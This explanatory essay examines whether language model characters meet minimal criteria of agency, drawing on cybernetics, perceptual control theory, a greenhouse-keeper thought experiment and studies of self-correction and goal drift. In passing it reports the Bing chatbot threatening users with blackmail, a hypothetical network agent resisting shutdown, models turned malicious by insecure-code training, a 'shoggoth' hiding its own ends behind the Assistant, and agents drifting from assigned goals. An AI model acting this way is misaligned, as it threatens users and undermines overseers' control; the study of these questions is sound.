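# Minimal and graded criteria of agency applied to language model characters

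## Language model characters and the question of minimal agency

A language model character is a person-like speaker, with recognisable dispositions, that a language model voices in text. The most familiar example is the assistant called ChatGPT or Claude, but a detective in a story written by the same model is also a character. Such characters often seem to pursue goals. They make plans, ask for what they lack and change course after a setback. Whether they count as agents depends on how demanding the definition of agency is. Minimal agency is a modest form that requires goal-directed, adaptive interaction with an environment, but not reflection, consciousness or moral responsibility.

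Several fields have developed modest criteria for agency. Cyberneticists, who studied control in machines and animals, looked for feedback. Theoretical biologists asked what distinguishes a living cell from the chemistry around it. Enactivists, who hold that mind arises in an organism's interactions with its surroundings, have added other criteria, as have proponents of active inference, who treat perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between a system's model and what it senses. Most of these researchers had organisms and control devices in mind. A language model character is neither of these; it has no body, and the computation that produces its words can produce a different character's words in the next paragraph.

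### How a character arises

The network is the trained weights together with the computation that turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write these probabilities as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far, called the context, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. At each step the network computes the whole distribution. A sampling program then draws one token from it, appends that token to the context and runs the network again. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes through this loop.

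The character, which is absent from that description, comes from the context. Shanahan and colleagues explain that to turn a raw network into a conversational partner, a developer needs a program that interleaves the user's text with generated text, and a prompt that the user does not see. The prompt begins as a script, with a preamble that describes the participants, followed by sample dialogue in which each line is labeled with the speaker's name. Because the training data contains so much human writing, the most likely continuation of such a script is something that a person who fits the description might say. That line is added to the context and constrains the next one. The conversation can also override the preamble's description, which is how users have led assistants to play characters that no designer intended. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it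 had threatened them with blackmail and claimed to be in love.

Training, prompt and conversation together determine who seems to speak, but they leave much about that character open. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot asked to think of an object without naming it has not picked one, and each of its answers only has to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, a different object may appear that is equally consistent with the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues similarly describe the character as a spread of possible characters that narrows as the text grows. They do not claim that the network represents these candidates internally. They also note an easy remedy for the game, which is to let the system write the object down in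 hidden notes. Unlike an unwritten choice, the notes are part of the context and so constrain later answers.

### Simulator and simulated character

The vocabulary for discussing these characters comes largely from *Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an essay about the GPT models of the time. A simulator is a rule that updates a state over time, and simulacra are the things that appear in the state as the rule runs. For example, the laws of physics are a simulator, and a student sitting an exam is a simulacrum. Likewise, the update rule of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, is a simulator, and a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, is a simulacrum. If the student fails the exam, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws of physics. Janus thought that people failed to make the same distinction when they credited GPT with the knowledge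 or aims of whichever character it had produced.

On this view, agency belongs to the characters. The network will continue the speech of a character with one goal as readily as that of a character with the opposite goal. It can also run several rivals in one scene and end the scene while all of them still have plans. Janus also considered the view that the network is itself an agent that cares only about playing roles, and argued that we should expect such an agent to steer conversations towards easily predictable text, try to improve itself and resist being switched off. Nothing in pretraining would produce those habits, because nobody samples the network's output and scores what follows from it, so the network has no consequences to form preferences about.

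That reply is good for networks trained only on prediction, but weaker for current assistants, because after prediction training developers reinforce some sampled answers and discourage others.

Shanahan and colleagues adopted the distinction between simulator and character but were more cautious about the characters. Janus wrote that GPT's simulacra can plan, test hypotheses and persuade. In Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account, a character merely appears to have beliefs and goals, to the extent that the performance is convincing, and a conversational system "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*". They add that the simulator has no agency of its own, even in a degraded sense. This difference reflects a dispute between realists, who think that characters exist as things with properties, and illusionists, who think that talk of characters only summarises a performance. More importantly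 for minimal agency, Shanahan and colleagues concede that once the role-play can send email or spend money, the line between playing at acting for oneself and doing it begins to look moot. They also limited their account to networks without fine-tuning and left open whether the distinction between simulator and character would survive it.

### The default assistant

By 2026 the assistant had become the main case. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend Janus's picture to fine-tuned networks. On their account, the network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters drawn from human writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) had made this point in terms of inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah add that post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant,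 and that each training example works as evidence about who this character is.

The model explains some results that are otherwise hard to make sense of. Researchers trained networks to slip insecure code into answers to ordinary requests, and the networks went on to express a wish to harm people. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, this wider malice did not appear. The code is the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only in the first. Later work also fits the model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used only third-person stories about human characters as training data, yet the assistant picked up habits from the characters it resembled. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) relies on this link between the assistant and characters in the training data. It builds the desired persona during pretraining, by inserting short reflections into the documents, and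 then uses post-training to attach the assistant to that persona.

These findings make it likely that the assistant is made of the same stuff as other characters. They do not show that the character accounts for everything the system does, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure about that. They ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency" and set out a range of answers:

- On the "operating system" view the network is a neutral engine, and any goal-pursuit belongs to the character that it runs.
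- On the "router" view post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. The choice can serve an end, such as keeping users engaged, that no single character has.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled alien creature, the network is an agent with its own inscrutable ends and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- There may also be an intermediate character, an actor who plays the Assistant, or a storyline that carries the Assistant towards an end it does not intend.

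One of their experiments shows why it is hard to choose between the shoggoth and operating system views. They wrote a message in the user's voice that proposed a coin toss to decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and had the network continue the message from the point where the result was due. Although the Assistant was not speaking, the network produced "heads", the preferred outcome, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias persisted across 50 variants, while the same network before post-training typically gave each outcome about even odds. A defender of the shoggoth view will say that the network has acquired preferences, while a defender of the operating system view will say that the Assistant's traits now affect what the network writes in other voices. The researchers do not think the result decides between the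 two views, and it is difficult to see how it could without a prior account of what makes a preference belong to one thing rather than another.

### Possible bearers

The philosopher David Chalmers has offered the most direct treatment of what the bearer of agency, the thing to which someone ascribes it, might be in a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a thread, the sequence that makes up one conversation. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, chooses something close to the last, a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, and calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon thinks the search for a physical location fails.

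The search matters for the narrower question of minimal agency because the candidates do different things. The network computes probabilities and retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the context supplies it. The network together with its sampling loop and interface, which Shanahan and colleagues call the simulator, produces text. A thread accumulates a history. The character has, or seems to have, the goals. A larger whole, such as the character together with its user or a set of instruments, may be the only candidate that ever changes a temperature.

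A single thread can contain many characters, and one character, the assistant, appears in millions of threads with much the same dispositions. Because of this consistency, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the assistant as a privileged persona and uses stable personas, with their own mechanisms inside the network, to distinguish one candidate mind from another. Similarly, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) locates whatever "self" a network has in the Assistant, partly because some networks can recognise their own writing after post-training but not before. If that is right, the assistant has a better claim to be one persisting thing than a character who appears only briefly, though it does not follow that the assistant acts on anything.

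### Three levels of agency

At a May 2026 symposium of IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argued that people should stop treating agency as a single all-or-nothing property. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports the three levels Sebo proposed. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, with which the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency, typical of adult humans, adds the capacity to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. Sebo connected the upper two levels more closely with moral status and responsibility, and advised against asking whether an AI system is "really" an agent.

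The definition that Marks and colleagues use, preferences about future states and reasoning about consequences, is already close to the intentional level. Most of the debate about characters takes place at that level or higher, and it tends to make little progress because human writing is full of people saying what they believe and want. A network trained on it will generate such statements whether or not anything in the system corresponds to them. With a simple animal, by contrast, observers can watch it adapt and still disagree about whether it believes anything. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, remarks that one can say a thermostat "thinks" it is too cold without expecting to discuss the weather with it. A character can hold that conversation, but whether it regulates anything, as a thermostat does, is an open question.

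This is the main reason to consider the minimal level by itself. At that level, what a character says matters little compared with what the system senses, what it changes and what would happen if it stopped. Each of Sebo's levels adds to the one below, so a character that fails to reach the first cannot reach the second by describing its intentions well. Anyone who thinks it can has to reject this ordering of the levels. Reaching the minimal level would settle much less, because it would leave the questions of consciousness and moral status largely unchanged.

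Even the requirements for minimal agency are disputed. At the same symposium, Facal reports, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre held that an agent must pursue ends of its own, and that current AI systems pursue only ends that others assign. By that criterion, a character whose goal comes from a prompt would not count as an agent, whatever other tests it might pass. Sebo cautioned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose aims owe much to biology and upbringing. This weakens the objection but leaves open what would make a goal the system's own.

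### The greenhouse keeper

We can apply the criteria to a specific invented character, a greenhouse keeper who wants the air at 20 degrees. All four versions of the example use the same network, and the context always begins with the same description of the keeper. The versions differ only in the arrangement around the network.

In version A, the keeper is a character in a story, and the network writes both the keeper's actions and the temperatures. The thermometer reads 16, the keeper lights the stove, and by noon the thermometer reads 20, but no real air has been warmed. The cold, the stove and the recovery all come from the same distribution over tokens, and a story in which the stove cracks and the seedlings die might have been nearly as probable.

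In version B the greenhouse is real and a user stands in it. The user types "16 degrees", the keeper asks for more heat, and the user turns up the heater and later types "19". The keeper's words can now be wrong about something outside the text. But the keeper can learn and change the temperature only through the user, who decides when to report, may misread the thermometer and can ignore the request.

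Version C removes the person. Every hour a program reads a sensor, appends the reading to the context and runs the network, and the keeper's reply sets the heater. Earlier readings and settings stay in the context. Shanahan held in 2024 that a simple conversational system lacks beliefs in the full sense because it cannot check its words against the world and correct them, and that access to tools gradually weakens this objection. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes the same progression, from text alone to images to actions such as running code. Version C is partway along this progression. Shanahan grants that when such a system carries out real actions, little separates a role-played goal from an authentic one. But he denies that the goal reflects any need of the system's own, and in version C only the plants need the warmth.

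Version D adds a file of notes that includes the description of who the keeper is. The program places this file at the head of the context every hour, and the keeper can edit it. Shanahan counts persistent memory among the additions that might one day justify talk of needs and selfhood, and D has a small amount of it. Unlike a thermostat, D can also change its own target temperature. If the keeper records that the tomatoes do better in cooler air and changes "20" to "18" in its own description, then an hour later the network, with its weights unchanged, continues the text of a keeper who wants 18 degrees.

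## Negative feedback as a test of purpose

The oldest of the modest criteria for agency came from weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the difference between the current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, developed this idea into a general account of purpose in animals and machines.

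The account suits language model characters because it does not depend on what they say about themselves. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's input (outside events that modify it) and output (the changes it produces in its surroundings). They deliberately left out the object's internal organisation.

### The 1943 classification

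Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive if that energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

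A machine can be useful to somebody without being purposeful. A clock is useful, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun is also useful, but it works just as well when fired at nothing in particular. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful because closing in on the target is part of how it operates.

Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees after starting to alter the movement, so the strike is purposeful behaviour without feedback. This classification is a little awkward, because Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Their reason was that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time, as the sight of the frog does before the snake strikes. They reserved "teleological"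 for behaviour that feedback guides.

Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. An amoeba only follows a source, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's.

A system that voices a character counts as active because the electricity that drives the computation does not come from the user's typed words. Prediction is also a minor obstacle, since a character who keeps a greenhouse can easily ask for heat before a cold night. Most of the difficulty concerns feedback.

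### The control loop

Engineers describe negative feedback with a target *r*, a measurement *y* and an error *e* = *r* − *y*. The controller's output depends on the error and pushes the measurement towards the target. The feedback is negative because the output reduces the error that caused it, whereas positive feedback would increase the error.

Suppose that the greenhouse keeper has a target of 20 degrees and removes half of the error each hour:

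*y*(next hour) = *y* + 0.5 × (20 − *y*)

If the air starts at 16 degrees, the error is 4 and the keeper adds 2 degrees. The next additions are 1 degree and half a degree, so the thermometer reads 16, 18, 19 and 19.5.

A heater on a fixed schedule could produce the same readings. Its timer would add 2 degrees in the first hour, 1 in the second, half a degree in the third and so on, whatever the temperature. If the greenhouse keeps all the heat it receives, nobody could tell the two apart on an undisturbed morning. But suppose that after the third hour someone briefly opens a window and the temperature drops by 3 degrees.

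| Time | Keeper | Scheduled heater |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| 1 hour | 18 | 18 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 19 |
| 3 hours | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Just after the window | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 hours | 18.25 | 16.75 |
| 5 hours | 19.13 | 16.88 |
| 6 hours | 19.56 | 16.94 |

The keeper's error jumps to 3.5 degrees, so the keeper adds 1.75. The timer adds the quarter of a degree it would have added anyway, and with the timer the greenhouse never gets above 17. The two differ in how they respond to a disturbance, so reaching the target on days without one is weak evidence of feedback.

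Feedback does not guarantee success. If the window stays open and the room loses 3 degrees every hour, this keeper's greenhouse settles at 14 degrees, where correcting half of the 6-degree error only replaces the lost heat. A keeper who corrected by two and a half times the error each hour would do worse, because the error would grow as the greenhouse went from 16 degrees to 26, then 11, then 33.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues described growing swings of this kind in a machine that overshoots a moving light. They compared the machine to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

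### The loop in the four versions of the keeper

Whether each version of the keeper contains such a loop depends on what the system measures, what holds the target, and whether the loop passes through anything the network did not write.

Version A, the story, only describes a loop, because none of its temperatures measures anything. The text of the story could arguably count as surroundings, since the network has to take in whatever the sampling program drew, but that would at most make some property of the text a candidate for control, not a temperature.

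In version B the loop passes through a real thermometer, a real heater and the user. If the user would have turned up the heater at 16 degrees without the keeper's advice, the keeper is not part of the loop. One way to test this is to have the keeper ask for less heat when the greenhouse is cold. If the user complies, the keeper's words were part of the loop.

Version C passes the test without a person's help. A sensor measures the air, the description in the context specifies the target, and the air warms or cools regardless of what the network predicts. If someone replaces "20" with "15" in the description, the greenhouse becomes cooler even though the weights, sensor and heater have not changed. This is a reason to ascribe the target to the character rather than the network. But the loop belongs to the network, program, sensor and heater together. An ordinary thermostat passes the same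 test, and the keeper's ability to explain the settings in good prose does not improve its result.

Version D may contain a second loop around the first. If the keeper lowers the target from 20 to 18 because the tomatoes are doing badly, this outer loop measures the condition of the plants and adjusts the temperature target. If the edit has nothing to do with the plants, there is no second loop. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could use plants that suffer at 18 degrees and check whether the target goes back up.

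### Powers's test for a controlled variable

William Powers, a control engineer, developed this way of experimenting into a method for psychology. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers 2011) describes a control loop with two independent variables, the target (which he calls the reference signal) and the disturbance. The full model contains many loops, which run in parallel and in layers. Version D with a working second loop would be a very small example of such a model.

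Powers's approach changes what an experimenter looks for. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a sugary meal. In an older psychology, the meal would be a stimulus and the body's change in glucose production a response. In control terms, the meal disturbs blood glucose, and the body then counteracts the disturbance. An observer cannot see an organism's target but can infer it from what the organism keeps stable despite disturbances.

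To run the test, an experimenter guesses which variable the system controls, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, or soon returns, the system may be controlling it, but something else could have kept it steady. A boulder, for example, hardly moves when pushed, but it is not regulating its position. The experimenter therefore has to show that the system's own action produced the stability and that blocking the system's sensor removes that stability.

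In version C, an experimenter could open the window and see whether the heater setting rises, then freeze the reading at 20 and open the window again. This time the keeper should leave the heater alone. Warming the sensor by hand would show whether the controlled variable is the air temperature or the sensor reading. If the heater setting falls while the air is still cold, the system controls the reading, and it controls the air temperature only as long as the reading is accurate.

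Characters require some additional precautions. A keeper may write anxiously about the cold without changing the setting, so the experimenter should score only the settings. The network's output is also sampled from a distribution, so one recovery may be luck, and the experimenter needs many runs with and without the disturbance. Finally, the experimenter should repeat the test with a different character in the same arrangement, such as a keeper who wants 15 degrees or one who does not care about temperature. If the opposition to the disturbance changes with the character's description, there is a case for attributing it to the character.

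An experimenter has less to disturb in Version A. They can change "20" to "12" in the story just after the keeper lights the stove, and the network may well have the keeper fetch more wood. But the network will also write whether the wood helps. In a case like this, the experimenter can only test a property of the text, such as whether a calculation in it is right, which researchers have already studied a good deal.

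### Error correction within a reply

People often claim that language models detect their mistakes only when someone prompts them to check. If that were true, a character's feedback would depend on its user, even in a text-only task.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested something close to this claim by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition the error sat in the assistant's own unfinished reply, which the network then continued. In the other it sat in the user's message. The wording and the question did not change. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

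1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

so that a model with no blind spot scores 0 and a model that corrects only the user scores 1. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The average blind spot across 14 open-source models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge, since they corrected the error when it came from the user.

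Appending the word "Wait" after the error brought out much of this ability, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered the right answer 11.7% of the time, and "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. With reasoning mode on, it scored 84.3%.

This last figure counts against the general claim. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, had a small or negative blind spot in Tsui's tests. Other models also correct errors without prompting. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports some self-correction of inserted errors in every model tested, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some non-reasoning models spontaneously wrote that they should double-check. The inserted errors still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek's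 R1.

Inserted errors are a good disturbance for Powers's purposes, but they may differ from the errors a network would make by itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and attributed them to someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this range as a lower bound on the mistakes they could have caught, and says that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

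Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, used only errors that the models made themselves. Four non-reasoning models, all from 2024 and with at most 14.7 billion parameters, worked through mathematics problems and rated their confidence after each step that the solution was still on track. Their average confidence at the first mistake was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. Theron then overwrote the stated confidence at the mistaken step. Writing in 10% instead of 95% raised the rate of later correction by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

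When Theron attached the same low figure to correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points. In terms of the control loop, these models had some ability to repair an error but lacked a usable error signal, which the experimenter supplied. Doubt that appears whether or not there is a mistake is like a heater that comes on regardless of the temperature. However, a network might still register a mistake internally without reflecting it in the confidence it states.

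The claim that models notice mistakes only when prompted is therefore about right for small models without reasoning training, but wrong for language models in general. Much of the difference seems to come from training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data that developers use for fine-tuning. The typical example in several ordinary datasets contained none, while the medians in two datasets generated by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. The content of the examples probably matters, because *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial errors did not produce self-correction, even when those errors covered the plausible mistakes.

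It is less clear which variable these systems control. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters insert a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's working. They then check the rest of the working and the final answer separately, because a model might answer correctly without correcting the false sum. Tsui's result also suggests that the models do not simply keep the text true. The same network corrects a false sum from the user but not one in the assistant's reply, so its response depends on which speaker made the error. In two of the models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes these cases, and shifting it towards the user case made the models correct their own replies more often.

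### Goal drift in long tasks

Correcting errors is of little use to an agent whose goal drifts. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave language models the role of portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those in a baseline run without this pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its assigned goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

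With a profit goal and a plainly worded prompt, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced them considerably. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, though every model showed some drift. Agents drifted more when they had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal.

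Arike and colleagues suspected that agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. Filling the context with one repeated token produced little drift. Replacing the agent's past replies with random strings produced more, but most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. They also point out that copying can look like adherence to a goal. An agent under pressure can keep acting toward its goal by repeating what it did at the start, much as the scheduled heater can match the keeper until someone opens a window.

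These models date from 2024, and later ones do better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 steps in any newer model they tried. They then had newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the settings they tested.

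Another of their experiments bears on what holds a character's target. After a model had pursued profits for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt as if the goal had been low emissions all along. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its thinking mode consistently failed to.

Unlike a thermostat, which stores its target in one place, a character has a target that depends on the whole context, including its description and the record of what it has done. Networks differ in how they resolve a conflict between the two. This complicates version D, because a keeper who has heated the greenhouse to 20 degrees for 200 hours may, on some networks, continue heating to 20 even though the notes now specify 18. Editing the description may therefore not change the target, and the only way to check is to disturb the temperature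 and see which value the keeper restores.

### Does feedback admit too much?

Philosophers soon objected to the 1943 account. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought its definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever something moves past it. The term "correlation" is no more restrictive, since it ordinarily covers almost any mutual relation. Taylor also restated negative feedback as what happens when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. This version does not mention a goal, and it seems to fit a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. He doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

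The 1943 classification excludes the marble because it is passive: its energy comes from the push and from gravity. It does not exclude the thermostat, and its defenders did not want it to. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Their main example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver.

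This reply works if the question is only about behaviour. Powers's test also answers part of Taylor's doubt about picking out goals. The torpedo turns if the target ship moves, but not if the spot on the sea floor where the wreck would settle moves. An observer can establish this without knowing what the navy wanted. But the test identifies a variable that the system controls, and Taylor meant more than that by purpose. He later tied purpose to belief and desire, both loosely understood, and Sebo's scale places these under intentional agency. Taylor could be right about purpose in that sense, and feedback could still be a reasonable requirement for minimal agency.

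Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both sides of the dispute largely accepted the concept of feedback on intuitive grounds. Rosenblueth and colleagues began with an object already separated from its surroundings, which is easy to do with a torpedo. For a character, the result of the feedback test can depend on whether the text counts as part of the object or as something outside it.

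### Whose purpose is it?

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different objection in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it, whereas an animal has purposes of its own because it has needs. It must keep eating to survive, so it matters to the animal whether its hunt succeeds. Joining a sensor to a motor by feedback does not create such a concern. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, makes the related criticism that cybernetic accounts overlook the need for an agent to whom the goal belongs.

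The 1943 paper anticipates part of this objection. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because the goal-seeking happens in its own operation, whereas a gun's aim depends entirely on the person holding it. Jonas set a stronger requirement, that the goal itself originate in the system. A cybernetician can reply that an observer couldn't tell from inputs and outputs whether a system meets this requirement, and that the account was never meant to cover more than those. This reply defends feedback as a way to classify behaviour, but it gives up the larger claim to have explained purpose.

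Powers's theory partly agrees with Jonas. According to WordDisk's *William T. Powers*, it distinguishes a thermostat, whose target comes from outside, from living systems, which generate their targets internally. Version C is like the thermostat by that standard, because its target comes from whoever wrote the description. Version D can change its own target, so it looks more like a living system in this respect. Jonas would probably still have denied that such a target could be a norm of the keeper's own, since a night of frost would kill the tomatoes but leave the keeper unchanged.

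## Three conditions for agency drawn from living cells

Jonas thought that an animal, unlike a torpedo, has purposes of its own because it has needs. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) builds a definition of minimal agency around this contrast. In short, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment, according to norms that arise from what it needs to keep existing. The coupling is the ways the system and its environment affect each other. The other terms come from an argument that begins with how researchers already used the word "agent".

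### What existing definitions share

By the 1990s, AI and robotics had many definitions of an agent. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig defined it as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser reviewed many definitions and settled on a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Barandiaran and colleagues objected that such definitions rely on words like "perceive", "act" and "goal", which are about as hard to define as "agent". For example, someone who doubts that a thermostat is an agent will also doubt that it perceives anything.

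They therefore looked for what the definitions have in common, and found the idea of "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". This gives three requirements: there must be a system, it must be the source of what it does, and it must act according to a norm.

The requirement that there be a system becomes the condition of individuality, which a system meets by marking itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. An observer can group almost anything into a system, as when somebody finds it useful to treat a table, a pen and a lamp as a workplace. A robot is not an individual on this account just because bolts hold it together and its designer decides whether it performs well. If every system owed its boundary to an observer, each observer would need another observer to draw its own boundary, without end, so some systems must draw their own. Jonas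 had described the identity of an organism as "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

The regress shows that some individuals do not depend on observers, but not that every agent must be such an individual. A person whose own identity does not depend on observers could still draw boundaries around robots. Excluding the robot also requires the premise that an identity that depends on an observer is not enough for agency. The argument for that premise comes later, from the origin of norms.

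### Being the source of an action

Interactional asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. One option is to require that the agent supply the energy for the interaction. This fits a cell that pumps ions across its membrane, but not a gliding bird, which steers with small wing movements while the wind supplies most of the energy. Another option is to test statistically whether changes in the system reliably come before changes in its surroundings. But this test may not distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because after the first split second their interactions with gravity and air are almost the same.

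Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They write *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of the environment:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and its environment each change in a way that depends on both. They hold under certain background conditions, and *p* stands for some of these. In the third equation, which applies only for a limited time, the system's state changes *p*. The diver's leg muscles end the contact with solid ground, and gravity then causes the fall. The person who slips falls in the same way but didn't bring about the change. An agent needs to make such changes repeatedly and systematically, but not all the time. In an extreme case, it may only be able to halt an interaction.

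The remaining condition, normativity, separates regulation from mere influence. An agent can fail at what it attempts, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm has to come from the system itself, so a robot does not meet this condition just because an observer judges its path to be good. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably at this level and allow that success can come in degrees.

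### The five cases

They try the conditions on five examples:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

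The gas has no limits except those its container imposes. A cell does maintain itself, and osmosis may benefit it by balancing its sugar concentration, but the cell's organisation does not cause the osmosis. The kitten's body needs to stay within a certain temperature range, so the mother's warmth meets one of the kitten's own norms, but the mother is the one who acts. A patient on the operating table is in the same position as the kitten. The tremor fails only the normativity condition, because the movement comes from the person's own body but is not aimed at anything.

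These cases show that individuality combined with only one of the other conditions is not enough for agency. None of them has asymmetry and normativity without individuality. Barandiaran and colleagues think this combination makes little sense, because the activity and the norm would not belong to anything. Even when a norm starts in society, some individual has to take it on and then succeed or fail by it. This is why individuality comes first, and why an argument rather than a contrasting example supports its place on the list.

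The tremor may fail interactional asymmetry as well as normativity. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an agent must act as a whole rather than be driven by a local mechanism inside it, and a tremor seems to be driven by such a mechanism. If the tremor does fail both conditions, the table has no case in which only normativity is missing.

### An organisation that produces all three

Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that a list like this could simply summarise our intuitions, so they look for a single kind of organisation from which all the conditions follow. They find it in the simplest living cells, drawing on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described life as autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components.

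Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a small example, a protocell with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

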